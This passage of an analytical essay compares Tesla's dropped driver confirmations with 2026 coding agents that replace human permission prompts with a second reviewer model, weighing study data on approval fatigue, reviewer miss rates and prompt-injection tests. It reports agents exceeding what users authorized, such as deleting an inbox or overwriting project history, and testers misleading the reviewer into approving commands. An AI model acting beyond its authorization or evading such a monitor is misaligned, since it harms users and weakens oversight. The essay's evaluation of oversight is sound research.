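| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The last column covers only people whose rules led to a prompt, so it leaves out the most cautious participants, who had chosen "never". But that selection can't explain the overall result. Whether automatically or with approval, 60% of unrequested actions went ahead in the third group, compared with 40% in the first. The study doesn't show why, but people who had written rules may have felt that they had already dealt with the risk.

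Both actions in the private information category went beyond the assigned tasks, so "never" would have blocked them without preventing any useful work. Only ten of the 35 people chose it, which made this category the clearest missed opportunity. But people didn't know in advance what would come up that day, and someone who expects to need an old message has a sensible reason to choose "ask".

People sometimes want an action they didn't request. Many would be happy for an assistant to confirm their flight, and in a simulation the lounge pass costs nothing. But participants also approved actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take. They did so in 24 of the 56 cases where a prompt concerned such an action.

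Yan assigned some later participants only to the rule-writing group, which weakened the randomization. Among the 94 people initially randomized, the gap with the first group was slightly larger, at 25 points. The session lasted about 11 minutes, so it provides little evidence of how people would revise their rules over months of use.

Writing rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but it didn't reliably save time because setting up the rules also took time. People in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so that feeling was a poor guide to how well protected they were.

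These results also cast doubt on the 90% reduction in risk that OpenAI attributed to Operator's confirmations. If Operator asks for confirmation in 92% of the cases that matter and users refuse 60% of the actions they should, confirmations prevent about 55% of those actions. That share may be higher for obvious errors, such as the wrong name on an email, than for an offer of travel insurance.

A firm "never" also depends on the software correctly identifying what each tool does. In a separate test, Yan used a language model to sort 120 tools into categories and found that a ban would have missed 14% of the tools it was meant to cover. Yan considers this sorting too unreliable to be a security boundary on its own.

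Yan suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one person, and a short countdown before reversible actions so that the user can cancel them. The countdown is a veto, like the one Tesla drivers have over unconfirmed lane changes. It would help a user who is watching the screen, but during an overnight run it would expire unseen, while a narrow rule would still apply.

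## 2026: a second model replaces the human approver

In Yan's experiment, participants who manually approved or rejected every action still let through 40% of the unrequested ones. A company that makes agents can improve the approval step or take it away from the user. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each built an automated reviewer, a second model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in the user's place.

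The two reviewers work in roughly the same way. Routine actions go ahead, many without reaching the reviewer. The reviewer blocks actions that look destructive, send private data elsewhere or go beyond what the user asked for, and the agent then looks for a safer way to continue. After repeated blocks (in Claude Code, three in a row or 20 in a session), the decision returns to the person.

### From preview to default

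Anthropic calls its version auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a research preview for Team plan customers, and the company's release notes date its start to the week of March 23, 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reports that an administrator had to approve the feature before anyone could use it.

Auto mode became available on the individual Pro plan in May, according to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026). In June, Anthropic offered it through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft to customers who turned on an option (Anthropic, 2026). A later version removed that requirement, according to Anthropic's documentation.

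On August 7, Anthropic announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. Users who had already chosen another default kept it, though Anthropic would ask some of them once whether they wanted to switch. Enterprise customers still had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change. On October 22, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the same three plans. It also said it would email Enterprise administrators before changing their organizations' default.

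By late November, Anthropic's documentation listed auto mode as the starting mode for new terminal and VS Code sessions in current versions of Claude Code on every plan, including Enterprise. Sessions still start with approval prompts in organizations with a special configuration for American health-privacy law, and when another program launches them with nobody present. Administrators, who in March had to act before anyone could use auto mode, had to act by November to prevent its use.

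Users who prefer permission prompts can keep them, but switching to auto mode takes one keystroke. When Claude Code asks to run a command, the possible answers now often include "Yes, and switch to auto mode".

Anthropic also loosened some of the reviewer's rules and tightened others between March and November. In March, Anthropic listed pushing changes straight to a project's main branch, the version its developers share, among the actions the reviewer blocked. By November the default rules allowed it. Repeated blocks had also ended a run in March if there was no person to ask, but by November the software refused the blocked action and let the agent keep working. Anthropic added new blocks too, such as one on reading the computer's own credentials when they are unrelated to the task.

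For some users, auto mode is stricter than their previous setup. It suspends broad allow rules, such as one that permits any Python program, and sends those commands to the reviewer. It also treats a restriction the user states in conversation, such as "don't push", as a reason to block. That offers some protection against failures like the inbox deletion, in which an agent ignored an instruction to confirm first. But the restriction can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation to save space, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

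### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Codex still works inside a sandbox, and most of its actions stay there. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, such as contact a website or edit a file elsewhere on the computer, the request goes to the reviewer, a second model. Requests to control another desktop application still go to the user.

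Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review.
- The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven.
- After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

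Manual approval would have interrupted someone for each of the 720 requests. In tests on artificial cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which the agent went too far, such as weakening security settings or permanently deleting something. Testers at OpenAI found ways to mislead it into approving commands, so Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee.

They argue for a second model because the agent's job is to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval request as another obstacle, while the reviewer has no task to finish. They also describe this arrangement as a stage on the way to agents with the same permissions as employees, in a "far future" that, according to a footnote, may come as soon as late 2026. The company was already planning to loosen restrictions again when it introduced the safeguard, as Tesla was when it introduced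 stalk confirmation in 2018.

OpenAI was slower than Anthropic to change its default approval setting. In May 2026, Codex still sent approval requests to the user by default, according to *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (Vaughan, 2026). GitHub Copilot and Cursor offer ways to reduce prompts that don't depend on a second model to recognize dangerous commands. Copilot's Bypass Approvals setting, described earlier, skips the prompts, and Cursor's sandbox limits what a command can reach.

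### What the prompts were catching

Anthropic's case for auto mode starts with how often Claude Code users approve permission prompts, which it reported as 93% in March and 97% in August. It takes the higher figure as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

Careful users might have approved nearly as many, as with the 93% figure. OpenAI's reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it handles, and OpenAI presents this as a sign that it is working well. Anthropic's data on plans is a better comparison. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, so they do push back when there is something to discuss. But a plan also gives people more to disagree with than a command to run a test.

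To test whether people reject dangerous commands at permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The vendor recorded each tester's answer, and Anthropic compared it with auto mode's decision on the same command.

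Anthropic gives the two totals and the number of commands that only one side stopped. The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 (89.0%) |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 (11.0%) |
| Total | 143 (13.6%) | 910 (86.4%) | 1,053 |

With auto mode alone, 937 of the dangerous commands would have stopped. If the tester's approval had also been necessary, the total would have risen by six:

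(937 + 6) ÷ 1,053 = 89.6%

Keeping a person like these testers as a second check would have raised the share from 89.0% to 89.6%, but that person would have had to answer every prompt in every session.

If testers had refused 13.6% of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed, they would have caught about 16 rather than six. Perhaps the commands that looked harmless to the model also looked harmless to people. If so, two checks that seem independent can fail on the same cases, and a second check adds less than you would expect from its own success rate.

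The testers also got worse during a session. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's results stayed flat. This is much more direct evidence of approval fatigue than the 97% figure. It isn't conclusive, because Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when the dangerous commands appeared, and people who got through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

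However, fatigue can explain only part of the result. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Asking less often might keep people closer to their early performance, but that performance was already poor.

### How much extra work would cancel the gain

Auto mode affects how many of an agent's mistakes get through, but it also leads the agent to take more actions, which creates more opportunities for a dangerous one. Anthropic says auto mode makes it more practical to leave Claude working for hours on large tasks, and the software also encourages Claude to keep going without stopping for clarifying questions.

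The testers missed 910 dangerous commands and the reviewer missed 116. The number of misses would be equal again if the agent attempted this many times as many equally dangerous actions:

910 ÷ 116 ≈ 7.8

A programmer who used to approve an hour of agent work each day and now leaves the agent running for eight would slightly exceed that number if each hour carried the same risk. The programmer would also get up to eight times as much work done, so the harm per task would still be no higher. But a company with one production database may care more about the total number of dangerous commands that reach it than the number per task.

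The answer depends heavily on how careful the person was. The next table keeps the reviewer's miss rate at 11% and varies the share of dangerous actions the person would have caught.

| Share the person catches | Increase in dangerous actions that cancels the gain |
|---|---|
| 13.6% (the testers) | 7.8 times |
| 50% | 4.5 times |
| 80% | 1.8 times |
| 89% | No increase needed |

For someone who catches 80%, doubling agent work would make auto mode the riskier choice. Someone who catches more than 89% is already safer approving by hand.

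The reviewer's miss rate is uncertain too. Anthropic's first published test used 52 real cases from its staff's sessions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The reviewer missed 17% of them, or about nine cases. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly range from about 9% to 30%. At a 17% miss rate, the testers' figure of 7.8 in the table would fall to about 5.

In most of those misses, the reviewer detected the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The planted commands in the tester study were clearly dangerous, so they may have been easier to detect than this kind of overreach. Anthropic has also changed the reviewer since March. The difference between 17% and 11% could therefore reflect a better model, easier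 cases or chance.

### Testing Anthropic's evidence

The testers may not have behaved like real users, which is a more serious problem for the 13.6% figure than chance, given that there were 1,053 of them. They had no project of their own to lose and no reason to know which folder or database mattered. A developer might approve routine commands by reflex and still stop at the name of the company's live database. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual, so the figure could be too high or too low.

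Anthropic also examined real user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious unrequested harm, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

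Nobody assigned these users to a mode at random. Auto mode was still optional then, and the people who chose it may have used it for safer work. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, which creates a less obvious problem. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode, and serious unrequested harm occurred in exactly 63 of each:

- If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions, including those 63, the share would be 6.3%.
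- If they flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, also including the 63, the share would be 2.4%.

The two modes would then be equally harmful, and the lower percentage would come entirely from flagging additional harmless sessions. That could happen if auto mode sessions were longer and contained more to flag. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to publish the share of each mode's sessions that were harmful. Longer sessions could also make auto mode look worse than it is, since they include more actions that could go wrong.

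Outside groups ran some of the tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organization, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions and showed Anthropic some of the ones the reviewer missed. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This is good evidence that the improvement carried over to new attacks, though the test attacks were harsher than anything an agent is likely to do unprompted.

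Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But an average of only 0.09% succeeded with auto mode off and no permission prompts, so the models resisted nearly every attack without the reviewer's help. The reviewer's effect was clearer in Codex, where 19.03% of attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, which could change that result.

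All the direct comparisons between people and the reviewer model come from Anthropic, which sells the product, and they compare auto mode with a person who clicks yes by habit. In March Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully, and that it was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". In its August announcement, the company still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

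### A better case than Tesla's

When Tesla made its lane-change confirmation optional in 2019, it published mileage and a conclusion, but not how many dangerous lane changes proposed by the car drivers had declined. Anthropic measured what its confirmation step caught by testing people and the replacement model on the same dangerous commands. It published the failures of both and let an outside group test the model on unseen attacks. Tesla still relied on the driver as the only safeguard after removing the tap on the stalk, whereas Anthropic replaced the user's check with the second model's.

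The two companies chose opposite benchmarks, and each choice made the confirmation step look less useful. Tesla assumed that drivers watch every lane change and so hardly need to confirm any. Anthropic compared auto mode with people who mostly didn't read the prompts and so got little benefit from them. Anthropic's benchmark is probably closer to how people behave. Neither comparison covers the people in between, who miss some dangers but catch the ones that matter most to them.

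The August change looks less like feature creep than Tesla's did, because Anthropic had measured how little the prompts caught. The evidence for the October change is weaker. Anthropic notes that its published figures are specifically for Claude Code, while the new default covers most Claude apps. Someone answering email in one of those apps has different habits from a tester writing code, and the agent can do different kinds of damage. Anthropic tested its browser agent separately, but mainly against deliberate attacks.

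### The case for repairing human review

The poor performance of Anthropic's testers could also be a reason to design better prompts. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that companies ask people to supervise agents without giving them the means to do it. A user has to get work done while judging actions that arrive faster than anyone can read them.

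Mitchell and colleagues also make a longer-term argument, that "oversight degrades the overseer". It builds on what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues fear that if tired people approve whatever sounds confident, and developers train new models on those approvals, the models may learn to produce confident summaries that discourage checking.

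Their proposed remedies fall into two groups. Developers could:

- ask users to record their own view before showing the agent's recommendation,
- require an explicit check before consequential actions, and
- group related actions so that a person can judge a finished piece of work.

Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, give the review to someone who doesn't benefit from approving the work, and plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. A reviewer who misses one could then be given a break or more training. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance.

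They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent acts and the person must follow its plan as it unfolds. They accept that explanations help, but do not think better ones would solve the problem, because explanations can also make people trust a wrong answer. They doubt that better-trained models will make oversight unnecessary, partly because developers train those models on human approval, which may be careless.

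This position paper doesn't test whether its remedies work together on real agents. Some of its evidence comes from different activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot. Many of the remedies also assume an employer. A person using a Pro subscription at home can't rotate with a colleague or hand the approval to someone with no stake in the result. OpenAI's second model does separate the approver from the person who wants the result, but it does so by giving the review to software.

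### Better approval screens

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested one such repair in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They start with a problem that reading an ordinary permission prompt more carefully wouldn't solve. A user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, and it then asks permission to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

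Eighty volunteers each made 12 approval decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's rules. The researchers assigned 20 people to each of four screens. Two of the screens showed the same facts, but one of them, the consequence screen, stated the combined effect of the action and its history in a single statement above the buttons.

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
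|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| User's rule and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence screen | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Unsafe approvals fell by more than half between the first screen and the last, mostly because people saw more information. The further improvement from the log to the consequence screen was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this is uncertain, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

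Better screens also take longer. At the median times in the table, 100 prompts would take about 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the consequence screen. If a company adopted the better screen without reducing the number of prompts, users would have a stronger reason to turn the prompts off.

These volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests even with the short description, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6%. The tasks were different, and the volunteers only had to review requests, half of which were unsafe. Someone who sees one unsafe request in a thousand has much less reason to expect one. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare, so the 24.2% figure is probably too optimistic for everyday use.

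The same paper also provides evidence for automated checks. Hossain and colleagues used the monitor behind their screen, without a human reviewer, to block suspicious actions by two small language models. Test runs in which an unauthorized action went ahead fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model also completed four fewer legitimate runs. They suggest letting software block what it can clearly identify and sending uncertain cases to a person with the missing evidence spelled out. Claude Code mostly brings the person back after several blocks, when the reviewer has already detected danger. If the reviewer misclassifies a harmful action as safe, the user is never asked about it.

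### Can people learn to look more closely?

Planted errors might help if people stay alert after finding out that they missed one. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied 36 people who used a coding agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect that the visible checks didn't catch. Participants resolved 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first round. After seeing how their solutions had really performed, they resolved 18 of 35 in the second.

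The increase from 28% to 51% is encouraging, though practice may explain some of it. Alertness also seems to fade quickly. When a hidden defect came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, participants resolved it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they resolved it in only 1 of 11. These samples are too small to show how often an employer would need to plant errors, but an occasional one may not keep people alert for long.

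Participants also rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 79% of the defects they missed, so an employer couldn't rely on reviewers to ask for help when their attention slipped. The participants were judging finished code, which gives people more time than a permission prompt does.

### Low stakes only

Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, tried to make approvals last without making them too broad. Their software lets users allow the agent to search one folder, for example, and prompts them again when the agent tries to go further. In a study, 16 participants chose a lasting permission for 46.3% of their decisions with this tool and 13.3% with an ordinary prompt. The lasting permissions were narrow and let about 42% of the agent's actions go ahead without a new prompt.

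The researchers also replayed 50 real Copilot sessions from six developers and identified 291 actions that exceeded what the user had authorized. Auto mode stopped six, while the researchers' tool flagged 278. The comparison favors the tool because the researchers defined which boundaries counted, and crossing one isn't necessarily harmful. Li and colleagues acknowledge that auto mode addresses a different problem. Still, many users would worry that auto mode allowed an agent working on one project to delete a folder belonging to another.

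Of the 16 participants, 14 said they would use a feature like auto mode only for low-stakes tasks, and one wouldn't use it at all. When asked to choose, all 16 trusted the new tool asking the user first over auto mode labeling an action safe. They had just used the tool in a study run by its developers, so they were inclined to favor it. Only three said they read permission prompts carefully, so participants were probably more cautious about letting auto mode approve actions than they were careful when approving actions themselves.

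Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes personally is close to what the 14 participants wanted, but the default applies to a session whatever its stakes. Tesla had a similar mismatch when it designed Autosteer for controlled-access highways but let drivers use it elsewhere. Anthropic does more to limit the risk. Its reviewer blocks production deployments by default, and users can require a prompt for particular commands and leave the rest to auto mode. But they have to set up those prompts in advance, and a session that begins with fixing a typo can lead to a change in a live database a few hours later.

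## The commercial and convenience pressures compared

Tesla and Anthropic offered very different evidence for removing their confirmation steps, but both had a commercial reason to interrupt customers less, because customers value their products for how much they do on their own. A simpler alternative explanation is that the systems improved and needed less checking.

The two explanations are hard to separate because they affect the same calculation. A confirmation step is worth keeping if the harm it prevents is greater than the attention it costs:

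*p* × *c* × *H* > *t*

Here *p* is the chance that a proposed action is harmful, *c* is the share of harmful actions the person catches, *H* is the cost of the harm, and *t* is the cost of answering. Suppose answering takes ten seconds of a programmer's time at $60 an hour, or about 17 cents, and one command in 10,000 is harmful. If the programmer catches 80% of harmful commands, the prompt is worth its cost when the average harmful command would do more than about $2,100 in damage. If the programmer catches 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the threshold is about $12,000.

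A better model lowers *p*, which can be a good reason to drop the step. Commercial pressure comes mostly from *t*, because users feel the burden of every prompt but rarely see the harm it prevents. A company that relies only on complaints will therefore learn a lot about *t* and very little about *p* or *c*.

### Complaints about interruptions

In the April 2019 post announcing that drivers could turn off lane-change confirmation, Tesla said customers had found Navigate on Autopilot "relaxing, enjoyable and fun". Most of them had been using it with confirmation on, so their praise is weak evidence that confirming lane changes bothered them. The post doesn't quote any complaints about it, and Tesla had already promised at the feature's launch to make confirmation optional. Tesla's 2016 decision to let owners switch off Summon's hold-to-move button is better evidence that it gave way to impatient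 owners.

The evidence is much stronger for agents. Anthropic presented auto mode as a balance between avoiding harm and "users' desire not to be interrupted", and users describe the same desire. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. One interviewee said the approval prompts defeated the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another called reading and approving requests exhausting.

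A prompt every ten seconds, if meant literally, is about 40 times as frequent as Tesla's lane changes, which came about every seven miles, or every six and a half minutes at 65 mph. Removing the confirmation also helps a programmer more than a driver. A driver has to sit at the wheel whether or not the car requires a tap, so removing it saves only a small movement. A programmer who doesn't have to answer prompts can do something else, which can save hours.

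Better models probably add to this pressure. An agent that can work for an hour without getting stuck produces more permission prompts per task than one that fails after five minutes, and more of them are harmless.

### Workarounds and official shortcuts

Some Tesla drivers defeated the attention checks by silencing alerts with a knee or reportedly putting a doll's head in front of the cabin camera. Tesla also considered removing alerts for some drivers. *NHTSA looking into Tesla’s possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers* (Bishop, 2023) reports that a Twitter user suggested ending hands-on-wheel alerts for people who had driven more than 10,000 miles with FSD. Elon Musk agreed and said an update was coming, which drew NHTSA's attention.

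The proposal sounds reasonable because it rewards experience, but 10,000 miles without a crash says little about one driver. Tesla's *Q3 2019 Update* (2019), a letter to shareholders, gives the American average as one accident per 500,000 miles. Someone who crashed ten times as often would still have about an 82% chance of driving 10,000 miles without an accident:

e^(−10,000 ÷ 50,000) ≈ 0.82

The exemption would also go to the people who had used the system most. In the Volvo study described earlier, the group that used driver assistance most was distracted about a third of the time. A driver with 10,000 miles may know the system's weaknesses better than a beginner, but may also be less likely to be watching when one appears.

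For Claude Code, Anthropic has published figures on how many users reduce the number of prompts:

- As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.
- 62% had either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.
- 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

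Many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic says 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed a program such as Python that can run almost anything. It isn't clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who had written rules. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone with a rule had effectively removed the check. If they are shares of those with rules, about 24% of all users had done so.

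These figures are good evidence that people dislike the prompts, but "workaround" describes their behavior only loosely. A programmer who clicks "don't ask again" is choosing an option Anthropic offers, while a driver who nudges the wheel with a knee is evading Tesla's check. The 62% also includes both people who once allowed a harmless test command and people who removed every prompt. The 25% is more informative, though Anthropic doesn't say how many of those sessions ran in a sandbox, where skipping the prompts may be sensible.

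The figures don't rule out better models as the cause either. People may have stopped reading prompts because the agent rarely proposed anything bad.

### Is the official version safer?

Companies can argue that people will bypass an annoying check anyway, so an approved shortcut with some protection is safer. Anthropic gives the example of Gusto, which adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers toward bypassing the checks entirely. Since mid-May, the automated reviewer had blocked something in about 10% of Gusto's sessions. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the reviewer is useful, but the figure doesn't measure how many of the blocked actions were dangerous.

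The argument is sound for people who have already turned off the prompts, since a reviewer that catches most dangerous commands is better than no check. It is a weaker reason to change the default for everyone. Suppose there are 100 dangerous actions, 25 in sessions that bypass permissions and 75 in sessions where a person answers prompts. The automated reviewer stops 89% of those it checks, as in Anthropic's tester study. The table shows how many of the 100 would be stopped, depending on how carefully people answer prompts and who switches to auto mode.

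| Share that people catch at prompts | Nobody switches | Only bypass users switch | Only prompted users switch | Everybody switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 10 | 32 | 67 | 89 |
| 50% | 38 | 60 | 67 | 89 |
| 95% | 71 | 94 | 67 | 89 |

Switching the bypass users stops about 22 additional dangerous actions in every row. Switching the others helps a lot if they are careless but does slight harm if they are very careful.

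The August change mainly affected the second group, because people who had already set a different default, including bypass mode, kept it unless they chose to switch. The workaround figures are therefore a good reason to offer auto mode, but the case for making it the default depends on Anthropic's evidence that ordinary users catch very little.

The argument also holds only if the official shortcut includes a check that the workaround lacks. Auto mode has one, but ending the alerts for experienced Tesla drivers would only have legitimized the workaround, unless the car monitored their attention in some other way.

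### Getting paid for autonomy

Tesla's accounts show a direct financial reward for releasing autonomous features. Customers paid for some of these features before Tesla delivered them. In its filing for the quarter ending September 30, 2019, Tesla (2019) lists Autopilot and Full Self-Driving features among its performance obligations, which are promises a company must fulfill before it can count the related payment as revenue. Until then, it records the money as deferred revenue, a liability.

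Tesla announced the software update containing Smart Summon on September 26, 2019, four days before the quarter ended. According to Fortune (2019), the release allowed Tesla to recognize $30 million of deferred revenue. Tesla confirmed the amount in its *Q3 2019 Earnings Call* (2019) and said it would recognize more as it brought Smart Summon to other markets and released new features. In its shareholder letter, Tesla said it expected to recognize nearly $500 million more over time for Autopilot and Full Self-Driving.

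The $30 million was about 17% of Tesla's $176 million pre-tax income for the quarter. It also accounted for about 0.4 percentage points of the automotive gross margin, which rose by 3.9 points from the previous quarter to 22.8%:

- With the $30 million: 1,222 ÷ 5,353 = 22.8%
- Without it: (1,222 − 30) ÷ (5,353 − 30) = 22.4%

Tesla would have made a profit without Smart Summon, so it didn't need to rush the feature out to avoid reporting a loss. The accounts don't show that financial pressure influenced the release date, though the timing is suggestive. Customers had already paid for the feature, so recognizing the revenue increased reported profit without bringing in new cash.

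Tesla recognized revenue for delivering Smart Summon even though the feature still required users to hold down a button throughout as a safeguard. This is evidence of pressure to expand what the car could do, but only indirect evidence of pressure to stop asking the driver for approval. The lane-change setting also had a commercial side, since Tesla offered it only to customers who had bought Enhanced Autopilot or Full Self-Driving.

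In its letter for the last quarter of 2019, reproduced in Shahan (2020), Tesla said that owners could now buy Autopilot and Full Self-Driving through its app, and that software would play "a growing role in our business model". Tesla could therefore earn money from an impressive new feature long after delivering a car.

The sums have since grown, though Tesla's accounts don't report autonomy revenue separately. Tesla's *Revenue Recognition* gives one total for FSD, internet connectivity, free charging and software updates. Tesla recognized $1,188 million of this deferred revenue in 2024 and $956 million in 2025, with about $3.9 billion still deferred at the end of 2025.

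The financial evidence for agents is less direct. When customers pay by the amount of text a model processes, an agent that works for hours earns the company more than one that stops to wait for an answer. But when subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, longer runs raise the company's computing costs without raising its revenue, unless the extra use leads subscribers to buy a more expensive plan.

Usage fees alone don't explain Anthropic's rollout. In August 2026 it changed the default first on subscription plans, while customers who used Claude through its API or other companies' cloud services still had to opt in. It also gave up some income by no longer charging Claude Code subscribers for the reviewer's extra processing, though it may have expected to gain from happier customers and heavier use later.

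Anthropic's sales argument is that among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, users "ship about 25% more" pull requests, or proposed sets of code changes. Anthropic doesn't explain how it made the comparison. If it compared people who chose auto mode with people who didn't, those who chose it may already have been more productive. More pull requests also may not mean more useful software. Salerno and colleagues cite research in which teams merged AI-assisted pull requests faster than human-only ones, with fewer recorded comments and reviews. Some of the checking skipped at the permission prompt may therefore have moved to a later review, or may not have happened at all.

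The reviewer missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. If the 25% increase in work is right and dangerous actions rise in proportion, the reviewer would let through about 14% of the original number (1.25 × 11%). Someone checking by hand, without the extra work, would have to catch more than about 86% to let fewer through. The extra work would therefore cancel only a small part of the reviewer's advantage over careless users.

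The customers Anthropic names are paying for agents that can work without someone answering each prompt. Nuro runs research agents overnight and reviews finished pull requests in the morning. Adobe uses agents to build and check web pages for more than 90 countries. Both uses also depend on capable models, since an agent that usually failed partway through would be no use however few questions it asked.

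### Rivals

Competition is a plausible reason for removing checks, but there is little evidence for it in either field. Tesla's April 2019 post on lane changes doesn't mention a competitor. The shareholder letter that autumn compares Tesla's battery range with other makers', but Autopilot's accident rate only with the national average. Tesla may still have been watching other carmakers, or trying to meet its own promises about self-driving.

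Rivals can also set a stricter example. BMW's remote parking already required the user to keep holding the key fob when Consumer Reports asked Tesla for a similar control in 2016.

The timing looks more competitive for coding agents. GitHub's Bypass Approvals, Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review all appeared in March and April 2026. The three companies may have been watching one another, or they may have responded independently to the same improvement in models. Anthropic had OpenAI's product in mind by August, when its announcement included a test in which Auto-review did worse against prompt injection. Anthropic was competing on the safety of the check that replaces user approval, which is healthier than competing on which product asks for approval least often. OpenAI still sent approval requests to the user by default in May, so the first company to move didn't immediately force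 the others to follow.

Internal records of why a company chose a particular release date would be much better evidence than the dates themselves.

### When nothing goes wrong

Experience can lower people's standards even without sales pressure. The security researcher Johann Rehberger calls this the normalization of deviance, Diane Vaughan's term for what happens when organizations get away with ignoring safety rules until doing so becomes part of their culture. It is one explanation for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes Rehberger's argument that companies let unreliable model output trigger consequential actions, usually without trouble, and then relax or skip human oversight because "it worked last time". Rehberger thinks they mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

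The mistake is easy to make because serious failures can be rare for each user and common overall. Suppose an agent does serious damage in one session out of 10,000. Someone with 750 sessions has about a 93% chance of never having seen it happen:

(1 − 1/10,000)^750 ≈ 0.93

A group of 1,000 such users would have about 75 serious incidents. Most of them could honestly say the agent had never done anything terrible.

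However, a reliable system also produces a record without failures. Someone has to look for failures deliberately to tell whether people are learning or just getting careless. Rehberger's warning applies well to Tesla's 66 million miles, because the company presented successful lane changes without saying what failures drivers had prevented. It applies less well to auto mode in Claude Code, because Anthropic planted dangerous commands and paid outsiders to attack the system. It also applies to a programmer who turns off permission prompts after a few weeks without problems.

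Salerno and colleagues asked people why they had become less careful about permission requests. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 33.6% said they paid less attention to requests than they once had. One interviewee had been concerned about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing similar requests repeatedly. Another said they had three hours to deliver something and decided not to read any of it. The researchers conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or deadlines, and that software shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference.

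This is a useful warning for anyone designing a system that learns from a user's past clicks, but the same survey also contains evidence of trust. Of the respondents, 31.8% watched an agent less closely after it had performed reliably, and 57% were more willing to grant permissions to a tool or company they trusted. The 82.2% who were more likely to approve a request when the agent worked in an isolated environment had a different reason. A mistake there does less damage, so their response is sensible even if the model hasn't improved.

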